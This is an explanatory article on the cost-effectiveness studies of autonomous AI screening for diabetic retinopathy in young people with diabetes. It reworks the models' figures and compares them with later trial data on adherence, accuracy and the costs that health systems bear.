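# Michael Abràmoff's cost-effectiveness analyses of autonomous AI eye screening in young people with diabetes

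## What problem do these studies address, and who wrote them?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors can often prevent the blindness if they find the damage early. People with diabetes should therefore have regular eye exams, but many young patients miss them. Since 2018, clinics in the United States have also been able to do the exam with autonomous AI, which is software that makes a diagnosis from photographs of the retina without a clinician reviewing the diagnosis.

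Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, led the group that developed the first such system. With Risa Wolf, Roomasa Channa, Harold Lehmann and others, he has also studied whether using it on young people is worth the money. In *Cost-effectiveness of Autonomous Point-of-Care Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2020), Wolf, Channa, Abràmoff and Lehmann modeled what families pay. A second model, from 2025, covers what health systems pay instead.

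### The disease in young people

Years of high blood sugar damage the small vessels of the retina. The earliest visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. The vessels then bleed, and parts of the retina lose their blood supply. The eye may respond by growing new vessels, a stage called proliferative retinopathy. At any point the vessels can also leak fluid into the center of the retina and make it swell (macular edema).

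The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a chapter of its yearly guidance to clinicians, warns that people whose sight is already in danger may have no symptoms. Screening makes sense for that reason and because treatment works. In one large trial of patients with proliferative disease, laser treatment cut severe vision loss from 15.9% of eyes to 6.4%.

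At any one time, roughly 4–9% of young people with type 1 diabetes and 4–15% of those with type 2 have retinopathy, according to Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. The risk rises over time. A long-term follow-up of people who developed type 2 diabetes in their youth found retinopathy in 49% of them after an average of 12 years. Wolf told a 2023 meeting that many of them were still in their mid-twenties, as Levine, Markel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*. Wolf also said that the incidence of type 1 diabetes had risen by about 20% over two decades, and that type 2 diabetes in young people had risen by 30%.

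Most of this early disease does not yet threaten sight. *Optimal screening practices for diabetic retinopathy in children and adolescents* (2026), a systematic review of studies in type 1 diabetes, found that sight-threatening retinopathy was rare and occurred mainly in older adolescents who had had diabetes for a long time. Finding retinopathy in a 13-year-old will therefore usually lead to better blood sugar control and closer monitoring, and probably not to laser treatment. This matters for cost-effectiveness because detecting a case does not necessarily prevent vision loss.

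### Who should have an exam, and who gets one

The standard exam requires a separate visit to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, who widens the pupils with drops and looks at the retina. The American Diabetes Association's schedule for young people, set out in *Children and Adolescents* (2025), differs by type of diabetes. With type 1, the first exam is due once the patient has had diabetes for three to five years and is at least 11 or has started puberty. Exams then follow every two years, or every four if an eye care professional judges the risk to be low. With type 2, the first exam is due at or soon after diagnosis, because the disease may have gone unnoticed for some time. Exams should then follow every year, though every two years may be enough for patients with well-controlled blood sugar and a normal exam.

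The association relaxed its eye exam schedule for type 1 diabetes after a 2019 analysis of adolescents in a long-running diabetes trial supported fewer exams. Any cost estimate depends on how often patients are screened, since yearly exams cost about twice as much as exams every other year and find little extra disease if the disease progresses slowly.

Only 35–72% of young people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams, according to Wolf and colleagues. The economic studies call this share adherence. Families commonly report that nobody made the need for an exam clear, that they couldn't find time for another appointment, or that they had no way to get there. Cincinnati Children's reports in *An Integral Part of Management* that only about half of its patients with diabetes got screened, which its diabetes director blamed on the additional appointment.

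The missed exams are spread unevenly. When Wolf and colleagues recruited 164 young patients in Baltimore, 35 had never had a diabetic eye exam. Of these, 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 37% of previously examined patients. They were also more often Black or Hispanic. These differences should be interpreted cautiously because the unexamined patients had typically had diabetes for a much shorter time (a median of 1.4 years against 7.3), and in a combined analysis only duration still predicted who had had an exam.

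### How the AI exam works

The AI exam removes the extra appointment because it takes place in the diabetes clinic, where the patient already has a visit. Staff with no training in eye care can operate the camera. The software guides the operator to take two color photographs of the retina, one centered on the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision) and one on the optic nerve. It checks the quality of each image and prompts the operator to retake any that are poor. Wolf and colleagues left out pupil-widening drops in their trial because their pilot work had shown that young people don't need them.

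All this takes about ten minutes. Within another 60 seconds the system gives one of three results:

- Disease present: the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.
- Disease not present: the patient should have another test in 12 months.
- Insufficient image quality, after three failed attempts: in the trial, these patients too were to get a referral.

Specialists grade retinal damage on a numbered scale from a treatment study. The system is meant to report disease as "present" at level 35 or above, or when the patient has macular edema at any level. It should clear a patient at level 20 or below with no edema. The advice to return in 12 months means screening twice as often as the association usually recommends for type 1 diabetes.

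Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. In the trial of adults that led to the system's approval, sensitivity was 87% and specificity was 91%.

### Which patients the approval covers

The system in these studies, then called IDx-DR, is now called LumineticsCore. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in April 2018, and *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in primary care and diabetes clinics since then. But the authorization covers only adults aged 22 and over. The FDA had cleared no autonomous AI for retinopathy in younger patients at the time of the 2020 study, and still had not when Wolf and colleagues reported their trial in 2024. For safety, a retina specialist also read every image in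 that trial.

As of early December 2026, there still seemed to be no autonomous AI eye-screening system cleared for children. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidance lists LumineticsCore and two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. EyeArt is for adults, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*, and AEYE-DS is for patients aged 22 and up, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *FDA clears first-ever fully autonomous AI portable DR screening* (2024). Another product, iPredict-DR, is also cleared only for adults, according to Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen garners FDA nod*.

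Some children's hospitals use the technology anyway. Cincinnati Children's introduced LumineticsCore in its pediatric diabetes center in October 2022, where its use in patients under 22 is off-label. Professional guidance allows for this. *Children and Adolescents* accepts retinal photography programs that use either a remote reader or "a validated assessment tool" to interpret the images, as long as patients who need a full exam are referred promptly. The evidence for that advice is graded B for type 1 diabetes but only E (expert opinion) for type 2.

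### The authors

Wolf is a pediatric endocrinologist at Johns Hopkins who treats children with diabetes. Channa, who works in ophthalmology, was at Baylor College of Medicine when the 2020 study came out and later moved to the University of Wisconsin. Lehmann specializes in health informatics at Johns Hopkins. Abràmoff holds posts in ophthalmology and engineering at Iowa. He founded Digital Diagnostics, which sells LumineticsCore, and has a financial interest in the company.

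Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in their 2022 paper on payment, warning readers that its first author creates AI and may therefore be biased toward paying for it. People who build an economic model choose which costs to count and which published estimates to trust, so a conflict of this kind is a reason to check the inputs closely, although it doesn't make the model wrong. Abràmoff, Wolf and Channa also helped to run the main clinical trial of the system in young people, so some of the same people produced both the models and the data that might confirm them.

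### How a cost-effectiveness analysis works

In a cost-effectiveness analysis, researchers compare the costs and benefits of two strategies. They divide the extra cost by the extra benefit to get the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the cost of one more unit of benefit.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 young patients, 50 of whom have retinopathy. In the first scenario, the clinic refers all 1,000 to an eye care professional, but only 400 go. The professional finds all 20 cases among them, and each visit costs the health system $100.

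Now suppose the clinic gives all 1,000 patients an AI exam at $60 each. The software has 90% sensitivity and specificity, so it catches 45 of the 50 cases and wrongly flags 95 healthy patients. About two-thirds of the patients it flags are healthy, which is normal when a disease is rare. All 140 flagged patients then go for a $100 visit.

| | Referral | AI exam |
|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 400 | 1,000 |
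| Cases found | 20 | 45 |
| Cost to the health system | $40,000 | $74,000 |
| Cost to families | $28,000 | $19,800 |

For the health system, the AI exam costs $34,000 more and finds 25 more cases, or $1,360 per extra case. Whether that is a good price depends on the value of finding a case, which someone has to decide separately. The software is worth buying for a health system willing to pay $2,000 per extra case, but not for one that would pay at most $1,000.

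The last row of the table changes the perspective, meaning whose costs the study counts. If a visit to the eye professional costs a family $70 in fees, parking and lost wages, and the AI exam costs them $10 because they are already at the clinic, then the AI exam saves families $8,200 as a group and finds more of their children's disease. Because it does both, economists say that the AI strategy dominates. The same software, used on the same patients, can therefore be clearly worthwhile for families but poor value for the health system that has to provide it.

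Missed appointments complicate the cost comparison because a missed exam costs nothing. If only 200 patients had gone to the eye professional, families would have spent $14,000 on referral. The AI exam would have looked more expensive, but referral would have found only 10 cases. The two options would have cost families the same if about 283 patients had gone, which is 28% adherence. The main result of the 2020 study is a break-even point of this kind.

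That study measures achievement by the true-positive proportion: the share of all patients, screened or not, who have the disease and whom the exam correctly identifies. If every image is readable, it is roughly

prevalence × adherence × sensitivity.

At the invented clinic, this gives 5% × 40% × 100% = 2% for referral and 5% × 100% × 90% = 4.5% for the AI exam. The AI exam is less accurate but finds more than twice as much disease because every patient takes it. Most of the argument for AI screening in young people depends on the middle term, the share of patients who complete the exam, so the results depend heavily on the adherence rates used in a model.

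The measure is also limited because it gives a mild case in a 12-year-old the same weight as a case that threatens sight, and it does not record whether the patient ever gets treatment. A model that counted years of good vision would need many more assumptions about how fast the disease progresses and who turns up for care. Abràmoff and colleagues caution that analyses of this type rest on many assumptions, especially about the value people place on their health.

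### The studies in order

- October 2020: Wolf, Channa, Abràmoff and Lehmann publish their model of what families pay, in *JAMA Ophthalmology*.
- 2021: Wolf and others publish the SEE Study in *Diabetes Care*, on the safety and accuracy of the AI exam in young people.
- 2023: Channa, Wolf, Abràmoff and Lehmann publish a policy model in *npj Digital Medicine* of how well AI screening prevents vision loss from diabetes.
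- January 2024: Wolf and colleagues publish ACCESS, a randomized trial of the AI exam against referral, in *Nature Communications*.
- 2025: Abràmoff and co-authors publish the model of what health systems pay.

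## What did the 2020 study assume, and what did it find?

Wolf, Channa, Abràmoff and Lehmann compared an AI exam in the diabetes clinic with referral to an eye care professional. Instead of recruiting patients, they took estimates from papers published between 1994 and 2019 and combined them in a decision tree, which is a diagram of what can happen to a hypothetical patient, with a probability and a cost on each branch. Adding up the branches, weighted by probability, gives the average cost and yield of each strategy.

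### The decision tree

The study's hypothetical patient is under 21, gets regular care for type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and has no known eye disease, according to AJMC's *Model Finds AI Diagnosis of Pediatric Diabetic Retinopathy Effective, Cost-Saving*. The decision tree covers one year because the researchers took yearly exams as the standard. It counts only the family's out-of-pocket costs.

Under referral, a patient who misses the eye appointment pays nothing, and any disease goes undetected. A patient who attends pays for the visit, and may also pay for treatment if the professional finds retinopathy.

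Under the AI strategy, the patient can also decline the exam. If the patient accepts and the software reports no disease, there are no further costs that year. If the software reports disease, the patient sees an eye care professional and pays for that visit too, according to HCPLive. Within the single year that the decision tree covers, a false alarm therefore adds to a family's costs, but a missed case does not.

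### The inputs

| Input | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Family's payment for an eye care professional exam | $35–$500, depending on insurance |
| Family's payment for an AI exam | $0 (with $100 as a high alternative) |
| Family's payment for treatment | $94 on average (possible range $0–$10,000) |
| Chance that a patient keeps the eye appointment | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the AI exam | 87.2% |
| Specificity of the AI exam | 90.2% |

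The treatment figure is low because it averages mild and severe disease, and many patients with mild disease need no treatment yet. A few families would pay far more. The authors estimated that 8% of patients might reach a $600 deductible, the amount a family pays before its insurance starts paying.

The accuracy figures appear in Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues' 2025 review of 18 economic studies, *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. They closely match the results that Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives for the trial Abràmoff led, which enrolled 900 adults in primary care. *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that the system could read the images of 96.1% of patients in that trial. Wolf's team had to assume that the software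 would do as well in children, and measured its accuracy in young people only later.

The 20% adherence figure used in the base case (the set of inputs behind the headline results) is harder to understand, because it is well below the actual rates of 35–72%. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, also quotes those rates in its summary of the study, *AI-Based Point-of-Care Pediatric DR Screenings May Improve Diagnosis Rates*.

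### The results

| | Type 1, referral | Type 1, AI exam | Type 2, referral | Type 2, AI exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive proportion | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Cases found per 1,000 patients | 6 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Mean payment per patient | $7.91 | $8.52 | $8.20 | $10.85 |

The AI exam finds four or five times as many cases and costs families slightly more. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratios are therefore:

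- Type 1: ($8.52 − $7.91) ÷ (0.03 − 0.006) = $0.61 ÷ 0.024, or about $25 per extra case.
- Type 2: ($10.85 − $8.20) ÷ (0.04 − 0.01) = $2.65 ÷ 0.03, or about $88 per extra case.

The ratios are slightly higher, at $31 and $95, in *Landscape and challenges in economic evaluations of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of 29 economic evaluations of medical AI by Kastrup, Holst‑Kristensen and Valentin (2024). Rounding can explain the gap, because a true-positive proportion reported as 0.03 could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. A value of 0.0257 for type 1 would give $31.

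Either way, finding another child with retinopathy costs less than $100. There is no agreed price for a correct diagnosis, but most parents would probably pay $95 for one.

The extra money probably goes on treatment. If each correctly diagnosed patient adds the average $94, treatment for type 1 diabetes makes up $0.56 of the mean payment under referral and $2.82 under the AI strategy, leaving $7.35 and $5.70 for eye visits. For type 2, the visits come to $7.26 under referral and $7.09 under the AI strategy. On this assumption, families using the AI exam spend a bit less on visits and more on treating disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the extra spending seems a poor reason to object to the test.

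If the 20% of patients who attend account for all of the $7.35, each eye visit costs about $37, close to the bottom of the $35–$500 range. Many families with high deductibles would pay much more under either strategy, since patients whom the software flags also need a visit.

### Where the extra cases come from

Based on the published numbers, the AI exam's higher yield appears to be only partly due to more patients taking it. HCPLive reports that the investigators attributed the low yield of referral to the 20% chance of a patient keeping the appointment.

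Dividing the referral results by 20% adherence gives 3% for type 1 diabetes and 5% for type 2. The formula given earlier makes these figures equal to prevalence multiplied by the eye care professional's sensitivity. Prevalence in the model must therefore be at least 3% and 5%, and higher if professionals miss some cases.

*Cost-effectiveness of AI for Pediatric Diabetic Eye Exams from a Health System Perspective* (Ahmed, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a later model, gave the professional a sensitivity of just 33%, meaning they miss two-thirds of cases, according to the table in Leigh and colleagues. The 2020 study's four authors all worked on that model too. If the 2020 study used the same figure, the implied prevalence is about 9% for type 1 and 15% for type 2. Those are the upper ends of the ranges that Wolf and colleagues quoted in their 2024 trial report (4–9% and 4–15%). The fit is very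 close, but it doesn't prove that the 2020 model used these inputs.

With those inputs, only 30–40% of patients would take the AI exam. Wolf's team set this share using relative odds, which measure how much more likely a patient is to accept an exam on the spot than to go to a separate appointment. An uptake of 30–40% is cautious for a ten-minute test at a clinic the patient is already visiting.

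But it would also mean that the AI exam's advantage comes mostly from accuracy. Going from 20% of patients to 30–40% at most doubles the yield, while going from 33% sensitivity to 87% multiplies it by 2.6. The comparison would depend heavily on the claim that eye care professionals miss two-thirds of retinopathy.

Other studies have used much higher sensitivities for ophthalmologists than the 2020 study's 33%. Among those that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, an Australian model used 84.8% and two Chinese models used 96%. At 84.8%, referral would find about 15 cases per 1,000 patients with type 1 diabetes instead of 6, and about 25 per 1,000 with type 2 instead of 10. The AI exam would still find more, at 30 and 40 per 1,000, but at most twice as many as referral.

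A smaller problem is that the 4–9% and 4–15% prevalence ranges cover retinopathy of any severity, whereas the 2020 model concerned disease serious enough to refer. If the model used the upper ends of those ranges, it probably overstated the number of cases that either strategy would find. This would make each extra case look cheaper than it is, but it wouldn't change which strategy finds more.

### Why the break-even point is 23%

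Referral costs only $7.91 per family in the base case because that average includes the four in five families who never go. Those who do go pay about $40 on average, including any treatment ($7.91 ÷ 0.20).

Each additional percentage point of adherence adds about 40 cents to the average payment under referral. If the AI payment stays the same, referral becomes more expensive than the AI exam at about 22% adherence for type 1 diabetes and 26% for type 2. The authors reported a single threshold of 23%, above which the AI exam dominates.

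In the base case, AI costs families more, but the assumed adherence rate is just below the point where that result reverses. At 30% adherence, which is still lower than the real rates the authors cited, AI would cost families less.

### Is the AI exam "effective and cost saving"?

The study's conclusion uses those words about children and their caregivers "at recommended adherence rates". That qualification is essential because the AI exam does not save families money in the base case. AJMC included the qualification in its article but not in the headline.

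With the qualification, the claim follows from the model. The recommendation is for every eligible patient to have the exam, and even actual adherence of 35–72% is comfortably above 23%. Here is a rough projection for 1,000 patients with type 1 diabetes, scaling up the referral results in proportion to adherence and leaving the AI results fixed:

| | Families pay | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Referral, 20% adherence | $7,910 | 6 |
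| Referral, 35% adherence | $13,840 | 10–11 |
| Referral, 72% adherence | $28,480 | 22 |
| AI exam | $8,520 | 30 |

As adherence rises and more patients see an eye care professional, the AI exam saves families more money but loses some of its advantage over referral in finding disease. At 72% adherence, it saves about $20 per patient and finds 8 more cases per 1,000. For type 2 diabetes, the lead at that rate shrinks to 4 cases (40 against 36). If referral were as accurate as the Australian and Chinese models assume, it would find more cases than the AI exam at adherence rates well below 72%.

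The projection is crude, partly because patients who are more willing to see an eye care professional may also be more willing to take the AI exam, which would raise both the exam's cost and its yield.

### What the model leaves out

The most fragile assumption is that families pay $0 for the AI exam. If they paid $10 and a third of patients took the exam, the average payment for type 1 diabetes would rise to about $11.85, and the break-even point would move from 22% adherence to 30%. At the study's high price of $100, referral would be cheaper for families even if every patient kept the appointment. That comparison is slightly biased against the AI exam, because a family that owed $100 for it after insurance would probably also pay more than $37 to see a specialist.

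Other omissions make the eye visit look cheaper than it is. Its cost range reflects copayments and deductibles, so it apparently excludes parking, travel and lost wages. The paper lists avoiding this visit as an advantage of the AI exam, and for families who live far from an eye clinic, that may be worth more than the fee.

The model probably makes the AI exam look better than it should, because it assumes that patients flagged by the software go on to see a specialist and pay for the visit. Some won't, especially if they had already been skipping eye appointments. Leigh and colleagues argue that economic studies tend to undervalue AI screening when they ignore follow-up, because patients who get an immediate result seem more likely to act on it. That is a fair point when the alternative is a photograph graded days later, but this study compares AI with an in-person specialist exam, where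 patients who attend have already reached the person who can arrange treatment.

The model also counts diagnoses rather than sight saved. Kastrup and colleagues criticize a colonoscopy study for a similar shortcut. It counted the growths doctors found, but many of those would never have become cancer, so the count can exaggerate the benefit. Counting diagnoses of mild retinopathy could exaggerate the benefit of eye screening in the same way. The one-year limit has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the cost of treating advanced disease that an earlier exam might have prevented. Nobody can tell from the 2020 model which effect is larger.

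Finally, the model leaves out the camera, the software and the operator's time, which a clinic or an insurer has to pay for.

### How independent reviewers rated the study

Kastrup and colleagues, who surveyed the methods of 29 evaluations, list the AI exam as the cost-effective option in the 2020 study. They recorded which strategy each study favored and did not recalculate the results. The 2020 study was the only one of the 29 that took the family's perspective.

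Leigh and colleagues were more reserved, classing the study's outlook for AI as "neutral" because the AI exam is cost-effective only if adherence to the standard exam exceeds 23%. They rated 13 of the 18 studies in their review "positive" and two "negative". The neutral label seems right for the base case but a bit harsh overall, because real adherence is above 23%.

The reviewers also judged the study to have "potentially serious limitations", using a checklist from NICE, which advises England's health service on value for money. They cited the authors' conflict of interest, the short time horizon, the restriction to patients' costs and the specifically American setting. Six other studies in the review received the same rating, and nine received the milder "minor limitations". The reviewers, who declared no conflicts of their own, did not accuse Wolf's team of skewing any particular input.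 The inputs that most deserve a second look are the $0 price and the accuracy of the eye care professional, since both favor the AI exam. The 20% adherence rate makes the AI exam look more expensive by comparison, which would be a surprising choice for authors trying to promote it.

The 2020 study's largest gap was that it did not analyze these systems from the health system's perspective, which its authors recommended for future studies. Ahmed and colleagues did so in 2025, and their base-case results ranged from an extra cost of $242 per patient screened to a saving of $140, depending on the size of the health system and the number of patients.

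## Do later trials and models support the 2020 result?

The 2020 model depended on guesses about how many young patients would take each kind of exam. Wolf and colleagues tested those guesses in ACCESS, a randomized trial that began in November 2021 at two pediatric diabetes clinics in Baltimore.

### How many patients take each exam

The trial enrolled 164 patients aged 8–21 who were eligible for screening, had no known retinopathy and had not had an eye exam in the past six months. One group had the AI exam during a visit to the diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye care professional, a scripted talk about why eye exams matter and a handout on how to get one.

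In the ACCESS trial, all 81 patients in the AI group completed their exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. With so few patients, the true completion rate for referrals could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 32% (the 95% confidence interval). That range includes 23%, the threshold above which the AI exam saved families money in the 2020 model, so the trial doesn't show which strategy costs families less.

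The 22% exam rate in the referral group makes the model's 20% adherence rate seem more plausible. Wolf's team had expected about 60%. But 22% probably understates yearly adherence, because the trial gave patients only six months to get an exam and excluded anyone who had recently had one. If the remaining patients had continued to get exams at the same rate, about 39% would have had one within a year, well above the threshold.

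The 100% figure is also hard to generalize. It comes from patients who had agreed to join a study of the AI exam, although only six of the 170 eligible patients declined. Some already knew the exam from an earlier study and may have been more willing to take part. All participants received a $25 gift card and a parking pass.

Uptake in an ordinary clinic may be much lower. *Clinical and Demographic Factors Associated With Diabetic Retinopathy Among Young Patients* (Ferm, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at Texas Children's Hospital that put retinal cameras in its diabetes clinics and had people read the images remotely. Over three years, 1,398 of the 2,828 patients who met the screening guidelines (49%) had photographs taken. Some of the rest may have had an eye exam elsewhere.

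In ACCESS, the software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care professional within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group. That comparison slightly favors AI, because parents who have just heard that their child may have eye disease have a stronger reason to go than parents with a routine referral. More than a third of the flagged patients still didn't go, whereas in the 2020 model they all did.

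Because the 2020 model priced the AI exam at $0, families' costs depend mostly on the total number of eye visits. That number was almost the same in both groups, with 16 visits among 81 patients (20%) in the AI group and 18 among 82 (22%) in the referral group. At equal prices, families in the two groups would have spent about the same on eye visits. But everyone in the AI group had an exam, and the visits went to patients with a positive result, while the 18 visits in the referral group turned up no disease.

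But if all 25 flagged patients had gone, the AI group would have made more visits than the referral group, many of them for false alarms.

### How accurate the software is in young people

The accuracy figures in the 2020 model came from adults. Wolf, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The SEE Study*, tested the software on 310 patients aged 5–21 and compared its results with the consensus of retina specialists who hadn't seen the software's results. The software could read the images of 302 patients. Its sensitivity was 85.7%, close to the adult figure, but its specificity was 79.3%, lower than the 90.2% in the model.

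The sensitivity estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 42.1–99.6%. The estimate and its interval match six cases detected out of seven, so one more miss would have cut the sensitivity to 71%. The specificity estimate, based on nearly 300 patients, is much more precise (74.3–83.8%). Specificity in ACCESS was almost the same, at 78.9%.

A drop of 11 percentage points in specificity sounds modest, but it has a large effect when most patients are healthy. Suppose 1,000 young patients take the exam and 50 of them have disease that needs referral:

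| | Adult accuracy, as in the 2020 model | Youth accuracy, from SEE |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 44 | 43 |
| False positives | 93 | 197 |
| Patients flagged | 137 | 240 |
| Share of flagged patients with disease | 32% | 18% |

The software finds about the same number of cases but produces twice as many false alarms. Even this may be too favorable, because 5% is a high prevalence for disease that needs referral. In SEE, 7 of the 302 patients (2.3%) had such disease. At that rate, only about one in eleven flagged patients would have it.

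The patients in ACCESS had more disease. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images put the software's sensitivity at 100%, meaning it missed no one with the disease. The software flagged 25 of 81 patients. With a specificity of 78.9%, this implies that 10 of the 25 had the disease and 15 did not, and that the software correctly cleared 56 of the 71 patients without the disease.

These false alarms cost families money. At the roughly $37 per eye visit implied by the 2020 results, 137 visits would cost the 1,000 families about $5,100, and 240 visits about $8,900. Referral would cost as much as the AI strategy if 14% of patients kept their appointments in the first case, and 24% in the second. This rough calculation leaves out treatment and assumes that every flagged patient goes. If only 64% go, as in ACCESS, the 240 visits in the second case fall to about 154, and the break-even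 point falls to 15%.

The lower specificity weakens the 2020 result but doesn't overturn it. Even at 24%, the break-even point is below the share of young patients who get exams. But after a false positive, a family with a high deductible could pay hundreds of dollars for a follow-up exam that finds nothing wrong with their child's eyes.

Young eyes may not always cause this many false alarms. *CHILDSTAR*, a study of a different AI system in 1,274 people aged 3–26 in Bangladesh, found a specificity of 98.9% for referable disease, with a similar sensitivity of 84.2%. Its reference standard was an optometrist's grading, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, which tested a third system in adults, found a specificity of 76% for referable disease, and lower values in patients under 65 and in those with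 type 1 diabetes. The software may affect the false-alarm rate as much as the patient's age does.

Only larger studies can measure sensitivity in young people precisely. Breakthrough T1D, a type 1 diabetes charity, describes a project intended to help get the system used in SEE cleared for this age group.

### Does frequent screening protect sight?

False positives also add up over the yearly exams that the 2020 model assumed. If errors were random, 69% of patients with healthy eyes would get at least one false positive in five yearly exams at the specificity measured in SEE. The real share is probably lower, since the software may misread the same eyes repeatedly.

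There is good evidence that most teenagers with type 1 diabetes need fewer screening exams. In *Screening Eye Exams in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes under 18 Years*, Gubitosi-Klug, Bebu and colleagues (2019) used data from a large trial from 1983–1993 in which participants had their retinas photographed every six months. Among the 195 participants who were 13 to 17 when they joined, nobody developed severe or proliferative retinopathy before turning 18. One developed significant macular edema, which went away without treatment. Their blood sugar was not especially well controlled, so the result doesn't seem to depend on unusually healthy patients. However, follow-up before age 18 averaged only 2.3 years, and disease that needed treatment became slightly more common in late adolescence.

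Results are similar in larger and more recent groups. HealthDay reports on a study of 12,535 patients under 21, 45 of whom said they had been treated for retinopathy. The researchers checked eye doctors' reports and treatment histories and found that none of the 45 had been. They suggested that the screening guidelines for type 1 diabetes might not be cost-effective. In England, *A Multicentre Study of Prevalence and Risk Factors of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Toh, Hulikere and colleagues, 2026) found retinopathy in 80 of 676 patients aged 12–18 with type 1 diabetes. Of those 80, 79 had the earliest grade and none had proliferative disease.

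NIDDK, the US government's diabetes research institute, estimates that matching the frequency of eye exams to each patient's risk could halve the number of exams in type 1 diabetes and save $1 billion over 20 years. The estimate comes from a long-running study of patients who are now adults, so only part of the saving would come from children.

The argument for regular screening is stronger in type 2 diabetes. *Global Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in Pediatric Type 2 Diabetes*, a meta-analysis, found retinopathy in 7% of young patients overall and in almost one in four of those with diabetes for at least five years. Most cases were mild, but a substantial minority of patients had proliferative disease or macular edema, which can both damage sight.

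Early disease isn't always trivial in type 1 diabetes either. Ferm and colleagues found retinopathy in only 57 of 1,640 young Americans, about three-quarters of whom had type 1, but 45 of the 57 cases were moderate, which is serious enough for a referral, and one was proliferative. Although the cases Toh and colleagues found were mild, they favor earlier screening because children diagnosed very young may have had diabetes for many years by the time they reach adult care. *Global Prevalence of Microvascular Complications in Children and Adolescents* also urges earlier and more routine screening, based on its finding that at least one in ten young people with diabetes has a small-vessel complication before age 20. But that figure includes kidney and nerve damage, so it is weak evidence for how often to examine eyes.

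These studies show how common retinopathy is, but they don't compare later eyesight between children who had frequent exams and children who had few. *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the International Society for Pediatric and Adolescent Diabetes recommends an exam every two or three years, which seems reasonable for low-risk patients with type 1. Yearly exams are easier to defend in type 2.

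The 2020 model's type 2 results are more relevant to a yearly program than its type 1 results. In type 1, a longer interval between exams would make a missed case matter more, because the patient would wait longer for the next exam.

### What health systems pay

The 2025 model by Ahmed, Dai and colleagues covers the health system's costs during the first year of AI screening. Referral costs rise with every patient who attends, while most AI equipment and support costs stay the same however few patients the health system screens.

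The totals in Ophthalmology Times' *Artificial intelligence supports screening more paediatric patients at lower cost* (2025) show that the model's range, from $242 more to $140 less, is per *additional* patient screened. At the high end, AI cost $10,441 more than referral and screened 43 more patients, or roughly $242 for each. At the low end, it saved $240,972 and screened 1,724 more, a saving of about $140 for each. The AI strategy broke even when a clinic screened 241 patients a year.

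Leigh and colleagues list the main inputs. For each site, the health system pays $10,000 to acquire the AI system, $3,000 to connect it to the clinic's computers, $10,000 for ongoing support and $2,800 for space. That comes to $25,800. An eye care professional's exam costs $172. The fixed cost per patient falls quickly as a clinic gets busier:

| Patients per year | All $25,800 in one year | Acquisition spread over five years ($17,800 a year) |
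|---|---|---|
| 100 | $258 | $178 |
| 241 | $107 | $74 |
| 500 | $52 | $36 |

These costs are only part of the model, which also includes staff time at $33 an hour. The model can't have charged the full $25,800 to every clinic in one year, because the cheapest AI scenario came to $19,368, as Modern Retina also reports. The last column of the table shows one possible explanation.

The published totals roughly fit health systems with 100 and 4,000 patients, where 52% of patients keep an eye appointment and 95% take the AI exam (the adherence rate SEE reported after its clinic introduced AI). Referral cost $8,927 in the smallest case and $357,072 in the largest. At $172 per exam, that is about 52 and 2,076 exams. Adding the extra patients whom AI reached gives 95 and 3,800 AI exams.

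Referral would then cost about $89 per patient. If fixed costs are $17,800, the other costs in the cheapest AI scenario are about $16 per patient. AI screening therefore saves about $74 per patient before fixed costs, and it takes 242 patients to cover those. The published break-even point is 241 patients, so this reconstruction is probably close to what Ahmed, Dai and colleagues did.

If so, the break-even point depends heavily on the 52% adherence rate. At the 22% seen in ACCESS, referral would cost only $38 per patient, and a clinic would need about 800 patients to break even. Poor adherence is the main medical reason to use the AI exam, but it weakens the argument that the exam saves a health system money. To adopt the AI exam, a clinic whose patients rarely see an eye doctor would usually have to decide that the extra exams are worth paying for.

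The model's sensitivity (89.3%) and specificity (88.2%) are also higher than those from SEE. If the health system pays for follow-up visits and 60% of flagged patients attend, SEE's lower specificity would add about $8 per patient and raise the break-even point from 241 to around 270.

Many clinics may not be that busy. The 1,398 patients photographed at Texas Children's came from six clinics over three years, or about 78 per clinic per year if they were evenly spread. The number of exams was somewhat higher, because Ferm and colleagues counted only each patient's latest one. A large children's hospital could still reach the threshold by sending patients from several clinics to one camera, but that would bring back some of the travel the AI exam is supposed to remove.

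Ahmed, Dai and colleagues left insurance payments out of their model. Including them could change the result for a particular clinic. They also measured success by the number of patients screened and followed up, so an exam that finds nothing counts as much as one that finds disease. Leigh and colleagues rated the model's outlook for AI as "positive" but graded it, like the 2020 study, as having "potentially serious limitations", citing this choice of outcome and the one-year horizon.

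### Longer-term models of adults

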